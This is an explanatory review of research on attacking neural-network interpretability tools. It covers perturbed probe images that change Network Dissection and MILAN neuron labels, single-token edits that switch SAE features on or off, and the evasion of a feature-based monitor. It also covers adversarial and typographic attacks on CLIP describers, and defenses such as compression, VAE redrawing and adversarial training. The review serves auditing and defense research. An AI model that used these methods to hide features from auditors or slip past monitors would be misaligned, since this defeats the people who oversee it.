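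Srivastava and colleagues first added random noise to every probe image. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, on a scale where color values run from 0 to 1, changed 6 percent of Network Dissection's labels in VGG16's last convolutional layer and 29 percent of MILAN's. At 0.05, the figures were 18 and 42 percent. Labels in earlier layers changed less, and in the seventh of the 13 convolutional layers the weaker noise changed none of Network Dissection's labels.

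The table shows how often designed changes to the probe images altered Network Dissection's labels, as a percentage of the channels tested. For the columns headed "any change", the program pushed each channel toward a randomly chosen concept, and any new label counted as a success. For the other columns, the new label had to match the chosen concept.

| Layer | Any change, 2/255 | Any change, 4/255 | Any change, 6/255 | Chosen label, 2/255 | Chosen label, 4/255 | Chosen label, 6/255 |
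|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, layer 2 | 48 | 52 | 55 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| VGG16, layer 7 | 35 | 58 | 67 | 5 | 14 | 26 |
| VGG16, layer 10 | 57 | 96 | 100 | 0 | 30 | 47 |
| VGG16, layer 13 (last) | 71 | 96 | 96 | 8 | 49 | 57 |
| ResNet50, first stage | 16 | 76 | 88 | 10 | 21 | 32 |
| ResNet50, last stage | 79 | 99 | 99 | 3 | 23 | 32 |

The direction of a change to the images affects the labels far more than its size. Noise of 0.02 moves a typical color value by about five steps, slightly more than the four allowed for the designed changes (4/255). Noise on every image changed 6 percent of the labels in VGG16's last layer, while designed changes to less than a tenth of the images changed 96 percent.

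Raising the response to the new concept is an important part of the attack. When the program only lowered the response to the old concept, it changed 54 percent of the labels in the last VGG16 layer at 4/255 and none in layer 2.

Forcing a channel to take a chosen label is much harder than just changing its label. At 4/255, the attack reached its target for 49 percent of the channels in VGG16's last layer and 23 percent in ResNet50's last stage. These figures are also imprecise. The VGG16 percentages are consistent with a sample of 51 of the layer's 512 channels, which would give the 49 percent a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

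The program also designed each set of changes for one neuron, which would suit a developer who wanted to hide only one. Hiding dozens with the same images is presumably harder, because a change that helps hide one neuron may undo the effect of a change made for another.

### From buses to beds

Channel 191 in VGG16's last convolutional layer responds to buses, and both methods label it "bus". Srivastava and colleagues tried to change the label to "bed" by altering 2,532 of the 63,296 images in Network Dissection's probe set, or 4 percent. With changes limited to 2/255, the IoU for "bus" dropped to 0.10, but the label stayed the same. At 3/255, the label became "bed", with an IoU of 0.17.

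For MILAN, the attack altered 800 of 36,500 images, about 2 percent, and changed one neuron's description from buses to beds at the same limit. MILAN uses only the 15 top images, so only a small fraction of the altered images need to end up among them. In a series of runs on this neuron, altering more images first moved the description toward "beds" and then away again, apparently because the changes began to affect the neuron's response to unrelated things. Across VGG16, the attack gave MILAN's descriptions a chosen meaning for at most 40 percent of neurons.

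In the bus-to-bed case, even the strongest changes lowered the network's accuracy on the probe images by less than 2 percent, so an auditor who checked that accuracy might not notice the tampering.

A developer could also use adversarial training, which means training the target network on perturbed images to make it less sensitive to them. This helped a little, reducing the share of labels that changed at 4/255 in ResNet50's third stage from 99 to 76 percent.

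### Why color and texture labels hold up better

In VGG16, the attack could change every label for an object, object part, scene or material. Labels for colors and textures were more robust, probably because color and texture detectors are most common in the early layers. A small change to the pixels goes through few calculations before it reaches those layers, so it has little opportunity to grow.

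Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, saw this growth in five classifiers. They altered photographs so that a network would mistake, for example, a garbage truck for a banana. The cosine similarity between the network's activations before and after the change fell faster and faster toward the deeper layers. With two of the attacks, it was close to 0.2 in the final layers of two networks. The attacks targeted the classifier's answer rather than a particular neuron, and the study measured activations, not labels. But the results suggest that the features an auditor most wants to read, such as those for faces or weapons rather than stripes, are also the easiest to disturb.

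### How many of MILAN's changes are just rewording?

Network Dissection picks its labels from a list, but MILAN composes its descriptions, so a new description may mean the same as the old one. Srivastava and colleagues compared the old and new descriptions with BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how similar the words are and gives identical phrases a 1. They judged 500 pairs by hand and chose a cutoff of 0.642, at which equal numbers of pairs were wrongly counted as changed and as unchanged.

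Individual cases show how crude this measure is. "Doors" became "wall", which scored 0.858 and counted as no change. "Plants" became "green grass", which kept much of the meaning but scored 0.49 and counted as a change. "A table" became "body parts", a complete change in meaning, but scored only slightly lower, at 0.45.

The cutoff gives the right total for the 500 pairs because the two kinds of error cancel out, but it can give the wrong total elsewhere. Suppose half of the 500 had really changed in meaning and the score misclassified a fifth of each half. If mild noise then reworded 100 descriptions without changing their meaning, the same cutoff would wrongly count about 20 of them as changed. Rewording could therefore account for a good part of the 29 percent that MILAN lost to noise, and it may help explain why MILAN looked so much more fragile than Network Dissection.

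In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, the original MILAN study, people who described the same neuron agreed with one another at an average BERTScore of only 0.17 to 0.27, depending on the network. It is uncertain whether the two studies calculated the score in the same way, but if they did, most pairs of these descriptions would count as "changed" even though nothing had been altered. This comparison overstates the problem, because one program varies its wording less than several people do.

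Designed changes had a much larger effect on MILAN than noise did. At 4/255, the average score in VGG16's last layer fell to 0.46, so a slightly lower cutoff would make little difference. It is still unclear how many of those descriptions became wrong rather than just different, because "green grass" and "body parts" score almost the same. The 96 percent figure for Network Dissection doesn't depend on BERTScore. But it counts a move to a closely related concept the same as a move to an unrelated one, so the 49 percent that reached a chosen label is the stricter measure.

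### Who is exposed, and does this apply to newer methods?

The attack works only if the auditor uses the altered files, so an auditor who collects the images independently and stores them safely is mostly protected. Publishing altered images in the hope that the auditor downloads them is unlikely to work, because the attacker would have to get hundreds of them into the collection, and resizing and compression might remove the changes.

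Both classifiers are about a decade old, Network Dissection dates from 2017, and MILAN dates from 2022. No one appears to have published a repeat of the attack using describers from 2025 or 2026. It would probably still work on many of them, because it changes which regions activate the neuron before the describer receives anything. A more capable describer would just describe the wrong regions better. An attack on the describer's own reading of an image depends much more on which describer the auditor uses.

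The closest newer test, which involved no attacker, is in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) resampled a probe set 100 times and relabeled the neurons with each resample. Each resample was as large as the original, but it repeated some images and left out a little over a third of them on average. The table gives the average share of runs that produced a neuron's most common label.

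| Method | ResNet50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 67% | 51% | 54% |
| Network Dissection | 79% | 91% | 28% |

CLIP-Dissect thus gave a different label in a third to a half of the runs, even though the images were unchanged. By comparison, the 6 percent of Network Dissection labels that changed under weak noise is unremarkable, but the 96 percent that changed under attack is a large effect, especially since the attacker altered fewer than a tenth of the images.

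Yan and colleagues recommend reporting a set of labels that together account for 95 of the 100 runs. This shows how much the label depends on chance, but it would not expose tampering. If an attacker alters 4 percent of the images, about 4 percent of each resample will be altered too, and the false label may look stable. Their mathematical guarantee doesn't cover tampering because it assumes that the probe images are a random sample of the kind of image in question.

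### Switching SAE features on and off with one word

Deliberate changes to the input also affect SAE features, though most of the evidence comes from language models. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) replaced or added a single token (a word or part of one) in short texts and recorded which features were then active. They tested two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B. To choose the token, they used the model's gradients to shortlist promising candidates, tried a batch of them, kept the best and repeated this for 10 to 30 rounds.

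The attacks targeted either the whole set of active features or a single feature, and some imitated a second, unrelated text. The results below are for attacks on Gemma-2-9B that altered harmful requests.

- **Disrupt the whole set.** Only 20 to 30 percent of the text's original features remained among the most active.
- **Imitate an unrelated text.** The overlap with the other text's features nearly doubled, from a starting point below 30 percent.
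- **Switch one feature on or off.** The attack worked on more than 60 percent of the selected features, and on about 90 percent when the aim was to switch them off.
- **Switch on the least active features.** This consistently failed, probably because many of them never activate on any input.

The rates for single features partly reflect how the researchers selected the features. When the attack imitated another text, they chose features that were active on one text and inactive on the other, so they already knew each feature could be switched on or off. But the rates are averages over every position in the text, and a real attacker would use the best position.

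Unlike the image perturbations, these text edits are easy for a person to see, although an automatic monitor might miss them. For example, replacing "to" with "mycelium" in the headline "Colgate to cut workforce" moved one feature from 4th to 1,247th place in the activation ranking.

The edit also changes what the text says, so perhaps the features should change. To test this, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the language model's activations to detect one broad property of each collection, such as whether a request was harmful or a headline concerned business. After the attacks, the classifiers missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often. The activations still encoded the general topic, even though many SAE features had changed. But a classifier that detects only business news doesn't test whether the activations also reflect the mushroom vocabulary, so some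 of the feature changes may be accurate.

For comparison, replacing one word with a synonym left 66 to 73 percent of the most active features in place, but did not switch any of the individually selected features on or off. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, offer a likely explanation. They studied SAEs that keep only the k highest-scoring features for each input and set the rest to zero, so a feature can drop out just because others overtake it. When they paraphrased texts for GPT-2, the active features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94 percent of the time, and those farthest above it 0.6 percent. Li and colleagues had tried to switch off the features with the highest activations. A designed change can move these features far enough to switch them off, but a synonym rarely does.

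Features near the cutoff can switch off even without an attack. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, rare features (those active on 0.5 to 5 percent of inputs) stayed active after a paraphrase 65 percent of the time when k was 32, but only 50 percent when k was 128. Raising k also made the SAE's reconstructions more accurate, so a developer who tunes an SAE for accuracy may make its rare features less reliable.

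These experiments changed whether a feature was active on a particular text, but not the feature's label. This matters most to someone who uses labeled features to monitor text. Li and colleagues also attacked two features from Neuronpedia in the sentences that activated them most strongly. One responds to words such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell". In a sentence about a stabbed man who hurled a radio against a post, changing "stabbed several times" to "stabbed Mesozoic times" switched the feature off at the word "hurled". A monitor relying on that feature would have missed the sentence.

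The same technique could probably change labels if the attacker supplied the texts that the describer summarizes. With a feature's strongest examples removed, the describer would have to summarize weaker ones, which may have a different theme. This is an inference, because Li and colleagues did not relabel any features.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) examined SAE features in CLIP's image network, using 10,000 pairs of clean and attacked images that differed by at most 0.02 per color value. When an SAE's reconstruction replaced the network's activations, the network classified at least 86 percent of the clean images correctly but at most 11 percent of the attacked ones, so the SAE had passed on most of the attack's effect. A describer that works from such features would therefore receive disturbed activations. However, the attacks were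 designed to change the network's classification, which is a different task from changing a chosen feature's top images.

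## Can an altered image fool the describer itself?

Srivastava and colleagues changed what the target network responded to. An attacker can also leave the target network's activations unchanged and alter the images so that the describer misreads them. In the five-image example, the feature activates at 0.9 on the dog on the lawn and 0.8 on the dog on the sofa, and "dog" wins by 0.521 to 0.359. Suppose small changes to those two pictures raise their similarity to "grass" to 0.40. "Grass" then gets 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.360 from the first picture, 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.320 from the second and 0.038 from the other images, so it wins by 0.718 to 0.521. The feature still detects dogs, and a person would still see a dog in each picture.

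### How a small change moves an embedding

A common version of CLIP reads images of 224 by 224 pixels with three color values each, or 150,528 values in total. Suppose, as an invented example, that changing any one value across its full range changes the image's similarity to "grass" by 0.001. Changing it by 1/255 of that range then changes the similarity by only about 0.000004. But an attacker who has the encoder's weights can calculate which direction raises the similarity for each value and shift all the values that way at once. The effects add up to 150,528 × 0.001 / 255, or about 0.59. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically change the similarity by about 0.0015. Real encoders don't respond linearly, so the program works in many small steps, as in the attack on the target network.

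Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, used this procedure to bring an image x close to any text y they chose. Their program searches for the change δ that minimizes

1 − cos(image embedding of x + δ, text embedding of y)

while no color value moves by more than a limit ε. They tested it on ImageBind and AudioCLIP, two models that extend a CLIP-style joint embedding to sound.

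In ImageBind, photographs and their correct labels had an average cosine similarity of only 0.29. An attacker can therefore alter a picture of a dog so that its embedding is much closer to the embedding of the word "grass" than a real photograph of grass is.

The error also carries over to anything that uses the embedding. A classifier, search engine or image generator built on ImageBind receives only the list of numbers, not the picture, so it can't detect a mismatch between them. The attacker doesn't need to know what the embedding will be used for, or which formula a labeling program uses to combine similarities into a label.

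### How often the attack works

Zhang and colleagues took 100 ImageNet photographs and assigned each a random target label. The table shows how often the target became the closest label after the attack, and the average similarity between image and target.

| Limit per color value | ImageBind, target chosen | ImageBind, similarity | AudioCLIP, target chosen | AudioCLIP, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
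| No change | 0% | 0.09 | 1% | 0.07 |
| 1/255 | 93% | 0.57 | 90% | 0.36 |
| 4/255 | 100% | 0.87 | 100% | 0.65 |
| 16/255 | 100% | 0.96 | 100% | 0.78 |

The two models picked the correct label for only 67 and 27 percent of unaltered photographs. The attack succeeded more often than that.

The attack also worked on image and text generation. When an image generator made pictures from the altered images' embeddings, a separate classifier identified the attacker's target in 64 percent of them. It identified the correct object in only 42 percent of the pictures made from unaltered images. The researchers also altered thermal images of street scenes to bring their embeddings closer to that of the text "A criminal with a gun". A language model given these embeddings described something unsafe in about two-thirds of cases, but never did so for the original images.

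The worked example assumes that the target network responds to the altered pictures as it did to the originals. This seems roughly realistic when the target network and the describer are different models. The separate classifier, which had no connection to ImageBind, still identified 77 percent of the altered images correctly at a limit of 16/255, compared with 85 percent of the originals. But if the auditor uses CLIP to label CLIP's own neurons, the same change will disturb both the activations and the describer.

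### Would a feature's label change?

No published study appears to have measured feature labels under attacks on the describer. The experiments above measured effects on classification and on generated pictures or text, and later ones added retrieval and captioning. Srivastava and colleagues did measure labels when they tested MILAN with random noise, but the noise reached both the captioning model and the target network, and the test could not show how much each contributed to the result.

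Applying these results to feature labels is therefore an inference, though a small one for methods like CLIP-Dissect. Picking the closest label for a photograph uses the same similarities that fill one row of Oikarinen and Weng's table of images and words. The main difference is that a feature's label depends on many rows.

Their preferred score also limits the damage that one image can do. An image that gives a word no support lowers the word's score by at most about 6.2 if it ranks first (minus log 0.002) and 3.5 if it ranks hundredth (minus log 0.03). An attack is hardest when, for all 100 top images, CLIP gives the right word a probability near one and the attacker's word a probability near zero. If altering an image reverses these probabilities, the attacker would have to alter the 44 highest-ranked images, leaving aside the formula's final term. In practice, CLIP will often spread its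 probabilities over several of the 20,000 words, so fewer altered images would be enough.

The inference is weaker for describers that write their labels. MILAN uses an older captioning model instead of a joint embedding, so the ImageBind results provide little evidence about it. Many newer describers are large vision-language models, and according to *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026), most such models use CLIP to process images.

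An attacker can make such a model output whole sentences of the attacker's choosing. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested LLaVA, an open model that combines CLIP with a language model. They chose six target outputs, including a warning to sell one's stocks, and tried to produce each one by altering ten different photographs. At a limit of 4/255, LLaVA produced the chosen text all 60 times. An attacker who supplied most of the top images could presumably easily mislead a describer that captions each image separately and then summarizes the captions.

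A researcher could easily measure the effect on labels directly by recording a feature's activations on clean images, giving the describer altered versions of the same images, and counting how many labels change. Repeating the test with activations from the altered images would show how much the target network adds to the effect.

### When the attacker doesn't know the describer

So far the attacker has had the encoder's weights. An auditor might keep the choice of describer secret, or use a commercial one whose weights are not public. The attacker can then optimize the altered images against an open model and hope that they also fool the auditor's describer.

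In Zhang and colleagues' tests, this worked when the two models were closely related and almost never otherwise. ImageBind's image network is based on a CLIP model with a vision transformer, and AudioCLIP's is based on one with a ResNet-50. Images built using an open vision-transformer CLIP fooled ImageBind every time but AudioCLIP only 1 percent of the time. Images built using an open ResNet-50 CLIP fooled AudioCLIP 88 percent of the time and never fooled ImageBind.

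Images optimized against both open models at once fooled ImageBind every time and AudioCLIP 90 percent of the time. All these AudioCLIP figures are for a partly trained version that was still close to the original CLIP. The images did not transfer to the fully trained version.

Amazon's Titan is a harder target because Amazon sells access to the embeddings but keeps the model private. Zhang and colleagues made random changes to an image, queried Titan for the new embedding and kept the changes that helped. This took about 21,000 queries per image and succeeded for 30 percent of 50 images. Starting from images that already fooled open models raised the rate to 42 percent, at a cost of about $1.08 per image. Only 3 percent of those images fooled Titan without further queries. Keeping the describer's weights private therefore helps, but much less if the attacker can query the same service.

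An attacker can also use many open models to design an attack. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) computed a single pattern that disrupts CLIP-type encoders when added to any image. Each step of the search used 16 encoders from a pool of 64 open ones, favoring those the pattern had fooled least. They then tested the pattern on nine encoders outside the pool, with changes to pixel values limited to 12/255.

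The pattern built on the large pool removed 76 percent of the original classification accuracy, averaged over the nine encoders and eight image collections, compared with 48 percent for a pattern built on one encoder. The large pool's pattern also lowered the caption scores of four vision-language models by 29 to 64 percent on a standard collection of photographs.

These figures are for patterns that push an image's embedding away from its original position without letting the attacker choose where it goes. The encoders associated some patterns with unrelated things, such as cheese. If an attacker added one such pattern to a whole probe set, many features might receive similar, absurd labels, and an auditor would probably notice. Huang and colleagues also built patterns that steer vision-language models toward a chosen text, but the averages above don't measure how often that works. An attacker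 who doesn't know the describer can therefore probably spoil a label more easily than choose a new one.

### Can the auditor clean the images first?

JPEG compression discards fine detail, which makes up most of a perturbation. Zhang and colleagues found that compression cut their attack's success rate from 100 percent to 5 percent on ImageBind and 27 percent on AudioCLIP. When they included an approximation of the compression in the search, the new images fooled the protected models 88 percent of the time on ImageBind and 94 percent on AudioCLIP. An auditor can therefore rely on compression only against an attacker who has not planned for it.

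They also tried to detect altered images by checking whether the embedding stays stable. A slightly cropped, blurred or recolored copy of a photograph should have nearly the same embedding as the original. In ImageBind, the average similarity between image and copy was 0.88 for clean photographs and 0.37 for altered ones. For the images designed to survive JPEG compression it was 0.78, and the values for individual images overlapped with those for clean photographs, although the attackers had not designed these images to pass the stability check.

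*Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025) proposes redrawing each image before the encoder processes it. The best version uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a short code, adds some randomness and reconstructs an image from the result. The reconstruction tends to look like a natural image, so it loses much of the perturbation. The defense makes ten reconstructions, runs the task on each and takes the most common answer.

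The researchers tested the redrawing defense on altered images from Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, using the task in which an image generator draws from the embedding. Without the defense, 62 percent of the generated pictures showed the attacker's target and none showed the correct object. With it, none showed the target and 43 percent showed the correct object, about the same as for unaltered images without a defense (42 percent). JPEG compression of the same altered images also reduced the attacker's success to zero, but only 25 percent of the generated pictures showed the correct object. Redrawing therefore preserved more of the picture than JPEG compression did, but this comparison doesn't show that it is harder to evade.

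To find that out, researchers need an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defense. In one such test by Akbarian and colleagues, the attacker had access to the VAE and searched for changes that would still work after the reconstruction. After 3,000 steps, the attack had failed on every image, and most similarities to the target were below 0.19. Without the VAE, the search generally reached 0.8 in fewer than 1,000 steps. A similarity of 0.19 would probably not be enough to change many labels. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with JPEG compression, attacks averaged a similarity of 0.17 to the target and succeeded 5 percent of the time.

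The result is encouraging, but one test of this kind is weak evidence. Akbarian and colleagues attribute the attack's failure partly to the VAE disrupting the gradients, which the attacker uses to work out which way to shift each pixel. A search without gradients, like the one used on Titan, might still find harmful changes. The paper is also inconsistent about its assumptions, because its discussion of earlier work describes an attacker who cannot optimize through the VAE.

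In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of attack can matter. They tested a different defense, a retrained version of CLIP, on 14 image collections. It classified 38 percent of the images correctly under each of two gradient-based attacks, but only 0.07 percent under AutoAttack, a tougher standard suite that includes an attack that doesn't use gradients.

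### Training CLIP on altered images

The most direct remedy is adversarial training, which teaches the encoder to match altered images to their correct texts. Zhang and colleagues expected this to significantly reduce the accuracy of joint embeddings. Newer results show that the reduction depends heavily on how much training the encoder gets.

The approach that needs less compute starts from a finished CLIP and trains it a little further. Earlier methods did this with ImageNet. Xing and colleagues instead used a million web images with their accompanying text, which is closer to CLIP's original training. They also added a penalty for moving an altered image's embedding far from its original position. Average accuracy on the 14 collections fell from 62.0 to 55.8 percent on clean images, but rose from 0.05 to 37.7 percent under AutoAttack at a limit of 1/255. Accuracy was only 20 percent at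 2/255 and 4 percent at 4/255, so the protection covers only very small changes.

Wang and colleagues instead trained an encoder, ΔCLIP, on altered images from the start, using about a billion web images. The table compares its accuracy, in percent, with that of OpenAI's CLIP and two versions of CLIP further adversarially trained on ImageNet with the TeCoA and FARE methods. The attacks were limited to 4/255. ObjectNet shows household objects in unusual positions, and EuroSAT consists of satellite images.

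| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | ObjectNet, clean | ObjectNet, attacked | EuroSAT, clean | EuroSAT, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 76.6 | 0 | 71.7 | 0 | 61.4 | 0 |
| TeCoA | 74.9 | 42.5 | 39.6 | 13.1 | 22.5 | 6.5 |
| FARE | 70.8 | 35.4 | 43.9 | 9.7 | 18.2 | 11.1 |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8 | 60.0 | 63.3 | 42.9 | 37.8 | 5.0 |

On ImageNet, ΔCLIP lost less than two points of clean accuracy and kept 60 percent accuracy under an attack that reduced ordinary CLIP to zero. The two methods that need less compute do fairly well on ImageNet but lose much more accuracy on other datasets, which Wang and colleagues attribute to overfitting to ImageNet. ΔCLIP is also larger than the other models and was trained on different data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. On pictures of cars, ΔCLIP was more accurate than OpenAI's CLIP, at 91.7 percent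 against 79.4, and it still reached 88.0 percent under attack.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) provides evidence that scale helps. It compared several robust image encoders after aligning them with CLIP, and those with large-scale adversarial training on web data withstood attacks better than those with adversarial training on ImageNet alone. But Wang and colleagues estimate that adversarial training often adds five to ten times as much computation, and their largest encoder took about a week to train on a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

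An auditor could use such an encoder in CLIP-Dissect without changing the rest of the method. This would probably make the attack on the describer much harder, but the labels might be worse for specialized images. For example, a medical or satellite classifier may have features that ΔCLIP can't describe well even without an attack.

Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. Huang and colleagues found that it did not hold up against other kinds, such as a conspicuous patch covering part of the image. Larger changes can also succeed: at a limit of 16/255, Wang and colleagues could still force a LLaVA model with the FARE encoder to produce their chosen text in 65 percent of trials, compared with 3.3 percent for their most robust model, which also had adversarial training in its language part. The altered images for their robust models tended to contain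 visible pieces of the target text.

### Ordinary-looking images that CLIP misreads

Compression, redrawing and adversarial training defend against changes to the pixels of an existing picture. An attacker can avoid these defenses by making a new picture whose visible content misleads CLIP.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, found a systematic way to do this. They traced how each neuron in CLIP's image network affects the final embedding through the later attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the image. Each neuron's effect was significant on less than 2 percent of images and pointed in nearly the same direction each time. Because that direction lies in CLIP's joint image-text embedding, they could approximate it as a weighted sum of a few text embeddings, which amounts to a label with several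 parts.

The parts often had little to do with each other. One neuron's list included a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and the words "yacht" and "cabriolet". If the same neuron is linked to both ships and cars, adding something to a picture of a ship can push the picture's embedding toward cars.

To exploit this, the researchers picked two classes, such as dog and deer, and selected the 100 neurons that did most to distinguish them. From these neurons' text lists, they collected 25 words that push the embedding toward "deer", leaving out synonyms for deer. A language model wrote scenes that combined a dog with some of these words, and an image generator drew them. The researchers then removed by hand any picture that showed a deer or lacked a dog. The table shows how many of 100 generated pictures CLIP assigned to the wrong class, averaged over three runs.

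| Picture shows | CLIP chooses | Words from the selected neurons | Words from random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Deer | 22.7 | 0.3 |
| Bird | Frog | 8.0 | 0.3 |
| Ship | Automobile | 7.0 | 1.3 |
| Ship | Truck | 5.7 | 0 |
| Horse | Automobile | 5.3 | 1.0 |

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* used a similar idea against an image classifier. MILAN's label for one of the classifier's neurons mentioned both animals and vehicles, and the researchers pasted such objects into unrelated photographs to change the classifier's answer. The labels there helped to fool the target network, whereas Gandelsman and colleagues fooled CLIP, which many auditors use as the describer.

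The success rates are low compared with those of pixel changes, but an attacker can generate many pictures, test them on CLIP and keep the ones that work. At the rate for dogs and deer, 44 misleading pictures would take about 200 attempts. But changing a feature's label is harder than this suggests. CLIP had to choose between only two classes in these tests, while a describer may choose among thousands of words, one of which may fit the added objects better than either class. The pictures must also activate the feature more strongly than the genuine photographs in the probe set. The added objects are also plainly visible, so an auditor who looks through the top images may wonder why the dogs keep appearing with unusual objects.

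## Can words written in an image decide the label?

When a picture contains a written word, CLIP often places the picture near that word in the joint embedding, whatever else the picture shows. Researchers call the deliberate use of this weakness a typographic attack. An attacker can write the word by hand, with no access to the model and no computation. The same error can happen by accident, because many ordinary photographs contain captions, logos or watermarks.

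### An apple with a note on it

In a well-known example, shown in The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, CLIP mistakes an apple for an iPod because of a handwritten note that says "iPod". *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) credits Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first noticing that the model was learning to read and with suggesting attacks based on this.

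OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* links such errors to neurons that respond to one idea in several forms. One neuron responds to pictures of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responds to piggy banks and the characters "$$$". The researchers made CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank by activating the second neuron. Labels such as "spider" and "finance" suit these neurons because the labels cover both the pictures and the writing.

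### Why captions teach a model to read

Web captions often repeat words visible in the picture, such as the title on a book cover, so reading those words helps CLIP match pictures to captions. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) measured how often this happens in LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion image-text pairs used to train many open versions of CLIP. A text-recognition program found writing in 55 percent of the images. In 61 percent of those, the caption contained at least one of those words. Counting near matches, about 30 percent of all caption words also appeared in the picture.

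The researchers then painted over the writing and measured how well each image still matched its caption using OpenAI's CLIP. The average similarity fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Painting over can damage a picture in other ways, so they also covered areas at random, using the outlines of text from other images. That lowered the similarity only to 0.326, so about three-quarters of the original drop came from losing the words. Some images matched their captions better without the writing, presumably because it was unrelated to the caption.

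The LAION-2B dataset contains only image-caption pairs with a similarity of at least 0.28 according to OpenAI's CLIP. This filter favored images whose captions repeat the writing in them, so later models trained on the dataset probably acquired CLIP's tendency to rely on writing in images.

### How a word reaches the embedding

Many versions of CLIP use a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and keeps a list of numbers for each. It also keeps one extra list, the class token, which belongs to no patch. In each layer, several attention heads gather information from the patches into the class token, and each head sets how much weight every patch gets. The model computes the image's embedding from the class token's final state.

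In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) examined where in a network information about printed words appears. They printed wrong class names on ImageNet photographs and trained two simple classifiers on the class token at every layer, one to identify the object and one to identify the printed word. Accuracy for objects rose gradually through the network. Accuracy for words stayed low in the early layers, rose steeply in the second half and exceeded 99 percent at the end in every model they tested.

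The researchers also measured how much of each head's attention goes to patches with text. A few heads, all in the second half of the network, were strongly biased toward text. To test whether these heads cause the errors, the researchers redirected their attention from the patches to the class token. The more attention they redirected, the less the printed word influenced CLIP's answer.

Ordinary probe sets already contain a good deal of writing. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, one of these heads had low attention to the patches for one group of images and high attention for another. The researchers looked through the high-attention group and found watermarks and copyright tags.

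### How often the written word wins

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test with real handwriting. Nine people photographed everyday objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated word on it, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". They produced 1,162 photographs, covering 660 kinds of object and 206 words. Each photograph has three versions: with the handwriting, with the note digitally blanked, and with the same word added back in a computer font. The model has to choose between the object and the written word, so random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

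The researchers tested 99 CLIP-type models and 12 larger vision-language models that answer in text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of them.

| Model | Blank note | Handwritten word | Computer font |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 97.6 | 39.7 | 20.2 |
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14 (336 pixels) | 99.2 | 33.9 | 26.4 |
| CLIP trained on LAION-2B, ViT-B/16 | 98.7 | 69.2 | 52.3 |
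| SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | 99.2 | 81.4 | 75.5 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5 | 58.4 | 61.5 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0 | 84.9 | 85.1 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1 | 52.0 | 64.8 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4 | 81.7 | 83.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 | 94.6 |

Handwritten words lowered the accuracy of the 99 CLIP-type models by 26 percentage points on average, from about 97 to 71 percent. Thirteen weak models scored below 92 percent even with blank notes. Their accuracy did not fall when a word was added, probably because they had too little training to learn to recognize written words. Without them, the average drop is about 30 points. OpenAI's original models did worst, and the two in the table chose the written word more often than the object.

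Model size made no clear difference, but training data did. Among models with the same ViT-B/16 design, one trained on an unfiltered pool of web images scored 88.7 percent on the handwritten notes. Another, trained only on images from that pool that OpenAI's CLIP had rated as well matched to their captions, scored 71.2 percent. This fits the idea that models trained on data selected by CLIP inherit its tendency to be misled by written words.

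Computer fonts are a reasonable substitute for handwriting in experiments, although they exaggerate the problem for CLIP-type models, which lost 36 points on average. For models with over 90 percent accuracy on blank notes, the printed word succeeded in about 95 percent of the cases where handwriting did, and in many others. The two kinds of text were about equally effective against the larger vision-language models.

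### Do larger models ignore the note?

LLaVA uses OpenAI's ViT-L/14 encoder, one of the most easily misled in the table. The note misled LLaVA in about 42 percent of cases with a 7-billion-parameter language model, but in only 15 percent with a 34-billion-parameter one. A better language model can apparently make up for much of the encoder's weakness. But size alone doesn't explain the results, because a 90-billion-parameter Llama model did worse than the larger LLaVA.

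Adding "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks." to the question made almost no difference. Westerhoff and colleagues also trained a small LLaVA with a CLIP-type encoder that was much less sensitive to text, but this LLaVA did no better on SCAM. They ran only one experiment, with one small language model and no tuning, so the result doesn't rule out the approach.

The newest models tested date from the first half of 2025, and several generations have followed, so current models may well do better than GPT-4o's 96.8 percent. That would help auditors who use a recent general-purpose model as the describer, but not those who use CLIP-Dissect with one of the original CLIP encoders.

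### Removing the ability to read

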